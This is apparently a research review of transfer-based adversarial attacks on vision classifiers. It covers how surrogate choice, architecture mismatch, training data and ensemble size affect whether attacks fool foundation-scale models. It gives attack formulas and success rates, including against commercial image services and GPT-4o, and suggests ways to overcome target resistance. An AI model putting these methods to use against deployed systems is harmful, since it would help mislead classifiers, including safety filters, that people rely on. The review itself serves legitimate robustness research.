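If transfer depends on shared features, fine-tuning a large pretrained model on ImageNet may make it easier to fool, because it learns from the same photographs and labels as a surrogate trained on ImageNet. Attacks from that surrogate should transfer less often to a zero-shot classifier with the same pretrained weights.

The closest studies provide only weak evidence that training on ImageNet labels makes a large model easier to fool. Their target models all have image encoders with well under a billion parameters, so applying the results to foundation-scale classifiers is an extrapolation.

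### One encoder, three classifiers

The best test would turn one pretrained encoder into a zero-shot classifier, a linear probe and a fine-tuned model, then test all three on the same adversarial images. The first two both score each class $c$ by taking the dot product of the image features $e$ and a vector $w_c$, then pick the class with the highest score. The main difference is that the zero-shot classifier gets $w_c$ from the class name, while the linear probe learns it from ImageNet labels.

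Suppose an attack changes the features from $e$ to $e + \Delta e$. The classifier then prefers a wrong class $j$ to the correct class $y$ if

$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot \Delta e \;>\; (w_y - w_j)\cdot e$$

The left side is how far the attack pushes the image towards class $j$, and the right side is the margin on the clean image. A probe usually adds a constant for each class, which doesn't affect the argument. The zero-shot classifier and the probe share a frozen encoder, so $\Delta e$ is identical for both, and any difference in success comes from the class vectors. Fine-tuning the encoder changes both $e$ and $\Delta e$, so comparing the probe with the fine-tuned model would show what happens when the features change too.

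Training on ImageNet labels could raise or lower the attack's success rate. It may teach the encoder patterns that the surrogate also uses, which would help attacks transfer. But it also makes the classifier more accurate, which probably widens its margins and makes it harder to fool.

The test also needs a second surrogate, trained on unrelated photographs and labels. If fine-tuning the target makes only the ImageNet surrogate's attacks more successful, the likely cause is the data that surrogate shares with the target. If attacks from both surrogates become more successful, fine-tuning has made the target easier to fool in general.

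### Lower clean accuracy distorts the comparison

Zero-shot classifiers usually make more mistakes on clean images than fine-tuned ones. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B classifies 70.2% of ImageNet images correctly zero-shot and 85.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. A comparison of raw error rates under attack would therefore include a gap of about 15 points that exists without any attack.

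The attack success rate adjusts for the fine-tuned model's higher accuracy before the attack by counting only images that each classifier initially got right. But this means the two classifiers are tested on different images. The fine-tuned model is tested on more images, including difficult ones that the zero-shot classifier got wrong before the attack, so it looks easier to fool than it is.

Keeping only the images that both models classify correctly creates the opposite problem, because it probably favours the more accurate model. Here it would discard at least 18% of the images that the fine-tuned model got right. A difference that appeared under both methods would be much more convincing than one that appeared under only one.

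### CLIP and supervised models under the same attack

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, come fairly close to the comparison. They used a ResNet-152 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on zero-shot CLIP models and on supervised ImageNet models of the same nominal architecture. Zhang and colleagues had no direct measurement of this kind when they claimed that CLIP resists FGSM images made for other models.

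The table shows their results for MI-FGSM. The relative drops are calculated from the clean and attacked accuracies.

| Architecture | Supervised: clean | Supervised: attacked | Relative drop | CLIP: clean | CLIP: attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 47.9% | 37% | 59.9% | 52.3% | 13% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 44.5% | 42% | 62.3% | 54.8% | 12% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 76.5% | 3% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 4% |
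| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 79.3% | 6% | 66.9% | 62.6% | 6% |

In this table, CLIP lost an average of 9% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 22% for the supervised models, so it was less vulnerable by this measure. Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude from their full set of attacks that CLIP is more vulnerable. Its average accuracy under attack is lower in this table, at 57.7% against 62.1%, but its clean accuracy was also lower.

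Their other measure, the median size of the smallest perturbation that fools the target, has the same problem. It is 0.446 for the supervised ViT-B/32 and 0.123 for the CLIP version, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The medians seem to include images that the target misclassified before the attack, since they match the perturbation budgets at which accuracy falls to about 50%. At those budgets, the supervised model has lost 36% of its correct answers and CLIP only 21%, so the two medians correspond to different amounts of damage.

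The ResNet rows fit the hypothesis, because the supervised models are about three times as easy to fool as the CLIP models. However, the supervised ResNets also have nearly the same architecture as the surrogate, while OpenAI modified the standard ResNet design for CLIP. The supervised transformers learned ImageNet's labels too, and they resisted about as well as CLIP. If shared labels were enough to make a model easy to fool, the transformer rows should also show a gap.

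The attack may have been too weak to reveal an effect of the labels. Adding random resizing (DIM) to MI-FGSM barely changes the figures for the transformers. Success rates are so low that even a large relative effect would amount to a few percentage points. The attacked accuracies also come from only 1,000 images, so each has a sampling error of more than a percentage point.

The supervised and CLIP models have separately trained encoders, so the table can't isolate the effect of ImageNet labels in either family.

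### Changing only the final layer

In a small test within the same benchmark, Wang, Jia and colleagues made a second version of each CLIP model, using prompts (the words placed around each class name) found by an automated search with ImageNet's labelled training images. Both versions used the same image encoder and were tested on the same attacked images.

Under MI-FGSM, the average relative drop across six encoders was 10.4% with the ordinary prompts and 11.6% with the learned ones. The drop was larger with the learned prompts for five of the six encoders. This fits the hypothesis, but the 1.2-point gap could be chance. Learning prompts also makes far less use of the labels than training a linear probe does.

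*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) compares two other ways of classifying with a frozen encoder: a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and copies the labels of the most similar training images. The targets were DINOv2-L and a large transformer from Meta's SWAG family, both classifying photographs of pet breeds. The surrogates were mostly CLIP models, so the comparison doesn't test overlap with ImageNet.

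Their attack ignores labels. It changes the image, within a budget of 16/255, to make the surrogate's features as different as possible from those of the clean image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate's image encoder and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. With two CLIP models as surrogates, DINOv2-L's accuracy under attack was 38.1% with the linear probe and 41.0% with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Across five sets of surrogates and both targets, the two classifiers' accuracies never differed by more than 3 points. The choice of final layer apparently matters little once an attack has moved the features far enough.

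*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports something similar for ResNets trained without labels. The models most vulnerable on ImageNet were usually still the most vulnerable when researchers trained linear probes on their encoders for other datasets. For MoCoV3, a contrastive model, universal perturbations (one pattern added to every image) reduced performance by 36% on ImageNet and 43% in the linear-probe tests.

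A linear probe alone therefore probably adds little vulnerability. If ImageNet training greatly affects transfer, the effect more likely comes from fine-tuning the encoder.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know which public encoder, or "backbone", the target started from. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones on four small datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers). In some runs they trained all the weights, and in others only one or three new layers on top. They then tested each classifier against attacks built using other classifiers from the same backbone, making about 20,000 comparisons in all.

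Compared with white-box attacks, the attacks lost the most strength when the attacker didn't know whether the target's encoder had been fine-tuned. Not knowing the training dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers had the smallest. The effect of the dataset fits the hypothesis, because a surrogate trained on the target's dataset learns from the same images and labels.

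But fully fine-tuned targets were much harder to fool than those with only new final layers, and the attacker's other knowledge made little difference against them. Fine-tuning evidently moved the target's features away from those of other models built on the same backbone. Fine-tuning a web-pretrained model on ImageNet might instead bring its features closer to those of an ImageNet surrogate. The study can't show whether this happens, because every surrogate shared a backbone with its target and none of the datasets was ImageNet.

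Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the backbone directly, using the same feature-based idea as Inkawhich and colleagues. This worked better than almost all the attacks made with tuned surrogates. In a separate test on ResNet-50s, knowing the backbone's weights helped at least as much as knowing the dataset and every other training choice without the weights. Shared weights therefore seem to matter at least as much as shared labels, and an ImageNet-sized surrogate shares no weights with a model like DINOv2-g.

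The researchers' success rates include images that the target misclassified before the attack. They also describe the backbone attack as better than a strong query-based attack, but they limited the query-based attack to ten queries per image, and such attacks often need thousands.

Fine-tuning protects the target less against a stronger attack. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) made adversarial images on pretrained vision transformers by looking for each model's most vulnerable layers. These images fooled fine-tuned versions of the same models more than 90% of the time on average, across three pretraining methods, three ways of fine-tuning and ten datasets. The attacker again had the target's pretrained weights, which is a much greater advantage than having an ImageNet classifier.

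### Sharing images and labels

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how much an attacker gains from sharing the target's data. It listed 18 attack methods, including MI-FGSM and DIM, and found that researchers had tested almost all of them on surrogates and targets with overlapping training images and labels, even though a real attacker may have neither the target's images nor its labels.

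To remove this advantage, they collected images from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes, with about 1,000 training images per class. Ten of the 25 labels don't exist in ImageNet. They then trained a generator network to produce universal perturbations that fooled the surrogates, and tested the perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2). They also repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy.

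| Surrogates | 14 classes, collected images | 25 classes, collected images | 1,000 classes, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

The drop was 4 to 14 points larger with the ImageNet surrogates than with the 25-class surrogates, or about 9 points larger on average. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and classes inflate published transfer rates.

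The size of that inflation is uncertain, because the ImageNet surrogates also learned 40 times as many classes from far more images. The number of classes matters even without shared data. For the first group of surrogates, going from 2 classes to 25 increased the drop from 33.6% to 53.9%. Some of the 9 points may therefore come from better surrogates. But the test could also understate the benefit of sharing data, because ImageNet's photographs also came from the web and the collected images may resemble them closely.

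Even surrogates trained without ImageNet images caused large drops in accuracy. Avoiding ImageNet labels therefore doesn't reliably protect a zero-shot classifier, although the targets here were small convolutional networks, which may be much easier to fool than a large transformer.

Targets with fewer classes were harder to fool. In a reversed experiment, which used ImageNet surrogates against targets trained on the collected images, the average drop was 31% for two-class targets and 50% for 25-class targets. The number of classes can't explain a difference between zero-shot and fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers, because both choose among 1,000 labels. It may matter for a content filter that only decides whether to allow an image.

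### Does fine-tuning make large models fragile in general?

Fine-tuning could also make a model easier to fool without making it more similar to the surrogate. Hwang and colleagues found large losses in robustness after fine-tuning, but they measured accuracy on unusual images, without adversarial attacks. They took models already fine-tuned on ImageNet, fine-tuned each one further on one of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or corrupted photographs, and tested it on the other seven.

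This second round of fine-tuning reduced the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B by 38.1 points but raised that of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-1K by 1.3 points. Models pretrained on more data lost more accuracy in several comparisons, but only among CLIP models and their fine-tuned versions.

The accuracy loss depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Switching to the AdamW optimiser and a much lower learning rate shrank it from 38.1 points to 4.8. Small datasets were the main cause. A CLIP model fine-tuned on only a few images per ImageNet class also lost accuracy, both on ImageNet and on the variants.

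Fine-tuning on the whole ImageNet training set had mostly the opposite effect. For the LAION-2B models, average accuracy on the eight variants rose from 53.5% zero-shot to 61.5% after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 63.0% on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) but fell from 80.6% to 68.8% on paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). These results give little reason to expect ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning to make a large model fragile, though robustness to unusual images is a poor predictor of robustness to attacks.

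It remains plausible that training on ImageNet labels makes a model easier to fool, and the evidence is strongest when the surrogate and the target are both convolutional networks. For large transformers, the evidence is too weak to show whether the labels have any effect. If they do, the success rates in TA-Bench overestimate how often attacks fool zero-shot classifiers, but nobody yet knows by how much.

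## How much of the resistance comes from a difference in architecture?

Nearly all the surrogates so far have been convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while most foundation-scale classifiers are vision transformers. Testing an attack from one on the other changes both the architecture and the size of the model. A large transformer may therefore resist an attack mainly because it processes images differently from the surrogate.

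TA-Bench gives the best estimate of how much resistance comes from a difference in architecture. Among its ordinary-sized ImageNet classifiers, transformers resisted adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 about 27 percentage points more often than convolutional networks did. Roughly 19 of those points seem to come from the architectural mismatch with the surrogate. No target in the architecture tests is known to be foundation-scale, so applying these figures to foundation-scale classifiers is an inference.

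### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. A single layer combines only nearby pixels, so it takes many layers to relate distant parts of the image.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch, $p_i$, by a shared matrix $E$ to get a list of features, $z_i = E p_i$, and adds a code for the patch's position. Attention layers then update each patch's features using a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Two patches in opposite corners can therefore affect each other in the first layer.

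These designs leave different patterns in the gradient. In a transformer, the gradient for the pixels of one patch is

$$\nabla_{p_i} L = E^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_i} L$$

Neighbouring patches have separate feature gradients $\nabla_{z_i} L$, so the pixel gradient can change abruptly at every patch border. Convolutional filters usually overlap. ResNet-50's first layer applies 7-by-7 filters at positions two pixels apart, so a typical pixel lies under about 12 positions and shares most of them with its neighbours. A perturbation that follows one kind of gradient may align only weakly with the other, which means a lower $p$ in the earlier toy model.

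### Swapping the surrogate

If transformers resist transfer attacks only because their architecture differs from the surrogate's, their advantage should reverse when the surrogate is a transformer. Li and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and ViT-B as surrogates.

They used the skip gradient method (SGM), which works on networks built from blocks that add a correction to their input, $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)$. The path that carries $z_i$ forward unchanged is called a skip connection. When the attacker computes the gradient, each block contributes a factor of $I + J_i$, where $I$ comes from the skip connection and $J_i$ is the derivative of the correction. SGM replaces this factor with

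$$I + \gamma J_i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

so that more of the gradient comes through the skip connections. Both surrogates have skip connections, so the same method works on both.

Li and colleagues added SGM to their strongest combination of image alterations, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows each target's accuracy under attack, so higher figures mean more resistance.

| Target | Type | Images from ResNet-50 | Images from ViT-B |
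|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | surrogate | 30.00% |
| VGG-19 | convolutional | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 7.92% | 36.40% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | convolutional | 29.42% | 37.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 28.52% | 33.66% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 48.32% | surrogate |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 47.64% | 28.76% |
| BEiT-B | transformer | 36.82% | 15.60% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 47.66% | 23.26% |
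| Mixer-B | neither | 38.70% | 25.92% |

None of these models has more than about 150 million parameters, yet their accuracy on the images from ResNet-50 ranges from 2.72% to 48.32%, so a gap this large can evidently occur without a foundation-scale target.

A fair comparison of the two columns has to leave out ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which each appear as a target in only one of them, and Mixer-B, which has neither convolutions nor attention. Against images from ResNet-50, the three remaining transformers averaged 44.0%, 26.9 points ahead of the four convolutional networks, which averaged 17.1%. Against images from ViT-B, the transformers averaged 22.5%, 11.4 points behind the convolutional networks' 33.9%.

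A simple model separates two causes. Let $h$ be the transformers' advantage against any surrogate, and $d$ the advantage that any target gets from differing in type from the surrogate. Then

$$h + d = 26.9, \qquad h - d = -11.4$$

which gives $h \approx 7.8$ and $d \approx 19.1$. About 70% of the transformers' lead against ResNet-50 therefore comes from the mismatch.

The split depends on which convolutional networks are compared. With only the two newer ones, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B, the lead against ResNet-50 falls to 15.1 points, of which 14.0 come from the mismatch and 1.1 from the transformers themselves. The model also rests on the assumption that a mismatch helps equally in both directions, and it uses only one surrogate of each type. Still, most of the lead comes from the mismatch with either set of networks.

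Mixer-B cuts the image into patches as ViT-B does, but mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention. Its accuracy on adversarial images made using ViT-B was 25.92%, within the range of the three transformers, which suggests that attention itself isn't the relevant difference.

### Resistance without a mismatch

ARES-Bench covers many more pairs of models. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used VMI-FGSM with a budget of 8/255 to make adversarial images on each of the benchmark's ordinary, pretrained and self-supervised models. They tested each model's images on all the other models and plotted the results as a heatmap.

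Transformers generally resisted transfer attacks better than convolutional networks did, and the original ViT design resisted them best. Attacks also transferred less between the two types than within them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in gradients, but they inferred it from the success rates without comparing the gradients. A comparison would need care, because networks of the same type can also have very different gradients. The five ImageNet networks described earlier had almost orthogonal gradients, and all five were convolutional.

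The best surrogates were ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional networks redesigned to resemble transformers. Liu and colleagues suggest that their gradients share features with those of both convolutional networks and transformers. If so, architectures vary along a scale rather than falling into two categories, and a target's resistance depends on how far its architecture is from the surrogate's.

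The largest model in ARES-Bench is ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters, and the largest pretraining set is ImageNet-21K. The heatmap is therefore evidence that architecture affects resistance at ordinary sizes, but it can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks above a billion parameters.

White-box attacks involve no architecture mismatch, so their results help explain why ViT resisted best. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on the same models. As the budget grew, ViT lost accuracy more slowly than Swin-B and two other transformers, XCiT-L and T2T-24. They link this to earlier evidence that ViT's loss changes more smoothly as the image changes. They found little relation between model size and white-box robustness among models without adversarial training.

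Results from query-based attacks support the same conclusion, since most of these attacks don't use a surrogate. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 and the small ConvNeXt-T resisted such attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In their plots, the two more resistant models had smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries. For transfer attacks, BlackboxBench pairs five ImageNet surrogates with 14 ordinarily trained targets and proposes a measure of how well adversarial images transfer between two models.

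In the toy model, an architectural mismatch weakens the attack by lowering $p$, while a smoother target weakens it because $\|w_t\|_1$ is smaller. ViT probably gains resistance from both effects when the surrogate is convolutional, but only from smoothness when the surrogate is another transformer.

Researchers have disagreed about whether transformers are more robust to white-box attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different perturbation budgets, since which of two models is more robust can change as the budget grows. An advantage at 8/255 may therefore not hold at 16/255.

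### The gap depends on the attack

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark confirms that transformers resist adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 better than convolutional networks do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. The table shows raw error rates at a perturbation budget of 16/255, averaged over three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and over four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

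| Attack from ResNet-50 | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 26.7 points |
| Patch-wise attack | 64.0% | 19.8% | 44.2 points |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 18.3 points |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 32.5 points |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 20.3 points |

The patch-wise attack takes larger steps and spreads any change that exceeds the budget onto the surrounding pixels. It did almost as well as VMI-FGSM on the convolutional targets but fooled the transformers less than half as often. A researcher who compared the two attacks only on convolutional networks would consider them equally strong.

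The transformers also differ widely from one another. Under GRA, the error rate was 46.3% for ViT and 72.9% for Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention. This 26.6-point difference is larger than the gap between the two group averages.

TA-Bench contains a more extreme example. GAPF trains a network to generate perturbations that fool a surrogate, in this case a ResNet-152. Its images fooled VGG-19 93.8% of the time but ViT-B only 14.2%. With the same surrogate and budget, the combination of image alterations fooled VGG-19 about as often, at 92.9%, but fooled ViT-B 50.5% of the time. Better attacks can therefore remove much of the apparent resistance without changing the surrogate's architecture.

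Newer attacks that use a transformer as the surrogate have nearly closed the gap. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) introduces FPR, an attack that alters how the surrogate processes the image by varying some of its attention maps (the weights between image patches) and averaging patch features over successive attack steps.

With ViT-B as the surrogate, FPR had an average success rate of 83.8% on convolutional networks and 84.7% on transformers. TGR, an older attack, was also almost even, at 76.2% and 77.6%. In TA-Bench, by contrast, images made with ViT-B fooled the transformers 11.4 percentage points more often than the convolutional networks. The studies used different attacks and sets of targets, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to FPR alone. The gap also depends on the surrogate. With CaiT-S, another transformer,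 one version of FPR reached 84.8% on convolutional networks and 89.8% on transformers.

The equal rates also show that the penalty for a mismatch depends on the direction of transfer, whereas the simple model assumed it was symmetrical. Images from a transformer can fool convolutional networks about as often as they fool other transformers, while images from a ResNet-50 still do worse on transformers than on convolutional networks in every row of the table above. Li and colleagues likewise concluded that transfer from transformers to convolutional networks is easier than the reverse.

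FPR also did well against commercial services whose architecture the attacker didn't know. Images made on ViT-B fooled Baidu's service on 43 of 50 photographs that it had classified correctly, and Alibaba's on 40 of 50. The older attacks by Mao and colleagues did poorly on average against services from the same companies, but the companies may have changed their models since that study. With only 50 photographs, each FPR rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

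### One architecture, three kinds of training

Li and colleagues treat ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B as the same architecture with different training. ViT-B usually learns from ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning, while DeiT-B learns from ImageNet-1K alone, with heavy image augmentation. BEiT-B first learns to predict the content of hidden patches and then trains on labels. (BEiT-B also encodes the positions of the patches differently, so the match isn't exact.)

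The table gives success rates from TA-Bench at 8/255. The three models are targets in the first two rows and surrogates in the last three, where each figure is the average over the nine other models. SE is the attack for vision transformers mentioned earlier.

| Role and attack | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, images from ResNet-50 with SGM | 51.7% | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Target, images from ResNet-152 with the combination | 50.5% | 51.5% | 64.9% |
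| Surrogate, I-FGSM | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| Surrogate, combination | 67.3% | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Surrogate, combination and SE | 64.1% | 81.4% | 75.3% |

BEiT-B was 11 to 14 points easier to fool as a target than ViT-B or DeiT-B. That is more than half of the 19 points attributed to the mismatch in architecture, so training can matter almost as much. But ViT-B and DeiT-B differed by only about a point, although ViT-B is usually trained on more than ten times as many images. More labelled data evidently doesn't guarantee more resistance within one architecture.

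The three models perform almost identically as surrogates under I-FGSM and differ by only 4 points under the combination. SE then raises the success rate from DeiT-B by 18 points and lowers the rate from ViT-B by 3. Training can therefore determine which attack works best on a surrogate, even when the architecture stays the same.

In a similar comparison in ARES-Bench, pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViT more robust to white-box attacks but Swin less robust, so the effect of training can depend on the architecture. Liu and colleagues also report that pretraining as a masked autoencoder reduced ViT's robustness, especially at large budgets, although they say in an appendix that it helped.

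If hiding patches during pretraining does make a model easier to fool, foundation-scale targets such as EVA and Pixio, which learned partly or entirely from hidden patches, may be less resistant than their architecture suggests. This is speculative because it rests on one BEiT model and a white-box result that the paper reports inconsistently.

### Patches, resizing and cropping

Transformers can also differ in patch size. The earlier sections described high transfer between transformers with the same patch size, but a different patch size doesn't prevent transfer. Swin-B starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, while ViT-B and DeiT-B use 16 by 16, yet images from ViT-B fooled Swin-B 76.7% of the time and DeiT-B 71.2%. Mahmood and colleagues also found high transfer from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/16, which have different patch sizes.

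Liu and colleagues credit patch-based input, larger filters and fewer normalisation layers for the robustness of modern networks to corruptions and unusual images. A pretrained ConvNeXt-L averaged 57.4% over ten test sets, matching the best transformer. TA-Bench's results on transfer attacks give less support to the role of patches. ConvNeXt-B cuts the image into patches and EfficientNetV2-M does not, but their accuracies on adversarial images generated on ResNet-50 were within one percentage point of each other.

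A target also prepares the image before classifying it, which can weaken the perturbation. ResNet-50, for example, normally enlarges a 224-by-224 image to 256 by 256 and then keeps the central 224 by 224. The crop removes the changes near the edges, leaving only the central 196 by 196 pixels of the original, or 77% of its area. Enlarging the image also blends neighbouring pixels, so a positive change next to a negative one partly cancels out. If the signs of neighbouring changes were independent, the blending would reduce the perturbation's typical size by about a third.

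Many earlier studies fed the adversarial image straight into the target, without the usual resizing and cropping. Li and colleagues tested images made on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM and found that restoring each target's normal preprocessing raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. They report similar drops with other surrogates and attacks. These drops are small, so ordinary resizing and cropping can't explain differences of 20 points or more between architectures.

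### Targets that take larger images

Some large models take much larger images than a typical surrogate. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 has a version for images 336 pixels wide, and SigLIP So400m has one for 384. Doubling an image's width is a much bigger change than the one Li and colleagues tested. The doubling makes every texture in the perturbation twice as large relative to the target's filters or patches, so a 16-pixel patch covers only an 8-by-8 block of the attacker's original pixels.

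The toy model shows how enlarging an image could limit a transferred attack. Suppose the target doubles the image's width and height by turning each pixel into a block of four. A white-box attack at the larger size could change each of the four values separately, but an attack made on the smaller image changes them all by the same amount. If the target's weights are equal in size and have random signs, the best shared change has only 37.5% of the white-box effect. If the four weights always have the same sign, the shared change has the full effect. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, since nearby pixels tend to carry similar information.

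An attacker can compensate for some of this. Random resizing should help, but the original version of DIM changes the size by only about 10%. An attacker who expects a target with a larger input size could perturb a larger image and shrink it only when passing it to the surrogate. The gradient can flow back through the shrinking to the full-sized image. Li and colleagues also recommend resizing the surrogate's input without cropping it, so that the perturbation covers the whole picture, however the target crops it.

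Input size may help explain the results for TA-Bench's additional targets. By the earlier rough estimate, images made on a ResNet fool the ten newer targets about half as often as they fool base-sized transformers. Eight of the ten are transformers, so a mismatch with a convolutional surrogate can't easily account for the difference. The standard ImageNet version of EVA02-L takes images 448 pixels wide, and EfficientNet-L2 takes 475 or 800 pixels, depending on the version. Both models are also larger than the base-sized transformers, so the averages can't separate the effect of input size from that of model size.

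## Does the resistance survive better-chosen surrogates?

A target may resist adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 because the target is hard to fool, or because a ResNet-50 is a poor stand-in for it. Changing the surrogate helps tell these explanations apart. Researchers have tried using more surrogates, surrogates pretrained on web images, and adversarially trained surrogates.

Much of the resistance disappears for base-sized ImageNet transformers. Attacks built on twenty convolutional surrogates fool ViT-B far more often than attacks built on four, even though none of the twenty is a transformer. There is less evidence on foundation-scale targets. A study that included DINOv2-g found that attacks rarely transferred between pretrained encoders, but it used a weak attack.

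Two of the attacks below, UnivIntruder and X-Transfer, produce one universal perturbation for all images. The others produce a separate perturbation for each image.

### More surrogates

With $n$ surrogates and a chosen wrong label $t$, a targeted ensemble attack minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_i(x'),\, t)$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased $n$ from 1 to 64. Their surrogates ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, and their seven targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models. They took 100 photographs and tried to make the targets return "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird", with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The success rate roughly followed

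$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log n + C$$

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of over 30% on ordinary classifiers. If that means percentage points between 1 and 64 surrogates, each of the six doublings added at least five.

They found that the slope $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varies with the chosen label and other settings. A low success rate with one surrogate therefore doesn't show how fast the rate will climb as more are added.

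Judging by its mean squared errors, the formula is typically off by five or six points, about as much as one doubling adds. It must also fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 in their untargeted tests because the success rate otherwise easily reached 100%.

Liu and colleagues motivate the formula with a proof that assumes the surrogates are independent draws from the population of models the attacker wants to fool. Under that assumption, as $n$ grows, the image approaches the one that works best on the whole population. They acknowledge that their models, all pretrained on ImageNet, don't meet the assumption. The assumption fits a foundation-scale target even less well, since the best image for fooling ImageNet classifiers may not be the best for fooling DINOv2. None of their seven classifiers is foundation-scale. They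 also attacked multimodal chatbots using 12 CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16/255, and GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object in 52% to 99% of its descriptions, depending on the object.

### Why an ensemble can fool a model unlike its members

The earlier toy model suggests how a large ensemble could fool a target that resembles none of its surrogates. Suppose the surrogates' gradients all have the same length, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of $c$. If the target's gradient has a similarity of $c_t$ with each surrogate's, its similarity with their average is

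$$\frac{c_t\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,c}}$$

Averaging over surrogates cancels the details peculiar to each one and keeps what they share. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity of about 0.006 between the gradients of three ImageNet surrogates. With $c = 0.006$, four surrogates double the similarity with the target, 20 raise it 4.2 times, and 64 raise it 6.8 times. Adding more surrogates can never raise it more than 13 times.

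A large ensemble can make up for a poor match if $c_t$ is small, but no number of surrogates will help if it is zero. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation describes a single step and Jiang and Chen found that gradient similarity on the clean image predicts transfer poorly.

Averaging also produces a very short gradient when the surrogates' gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. Liu and colleagues found that this makes MI-FGSM stall when the ensemble is large. For their main results, they used an attack that favours directions the surrogates agree on.

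### Twenty convolutional surrogates against transformers

Yang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that better surrogates can overcome an architecture mismatch. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their 20 surrogates were all convolutional, including ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets. Every model classified all the clean images correctly, so the error rates in the table are also attack success rates. VT is the variance tuning from VMI-FGSM, and PGN is an attack that searches for flat regions of the loss.

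| Attack | Inception-v4, 4 surrogates | Inception-v4, 20 surrogates | ViT-B, 4 surrogates | ViT-B, 20 surrogates | Swin-B, 4 surrogates | Swin-B, 20 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.7% | 99.3% | 54.7% | 85.5% | 52.0% | 87.4% |
| TIM | 90.5% | 99.1% | 64.9% | 88.1% | 51.0% | 82.1% |
| DIM | 96.5% | 99.4% | 74.9% | 92.9% | 68.5% | 91.6% |
| VT | 95.3% | 99.4% | 75.0% | 92.4% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
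| PGN | 97.5% | 98.9% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 93.2% |

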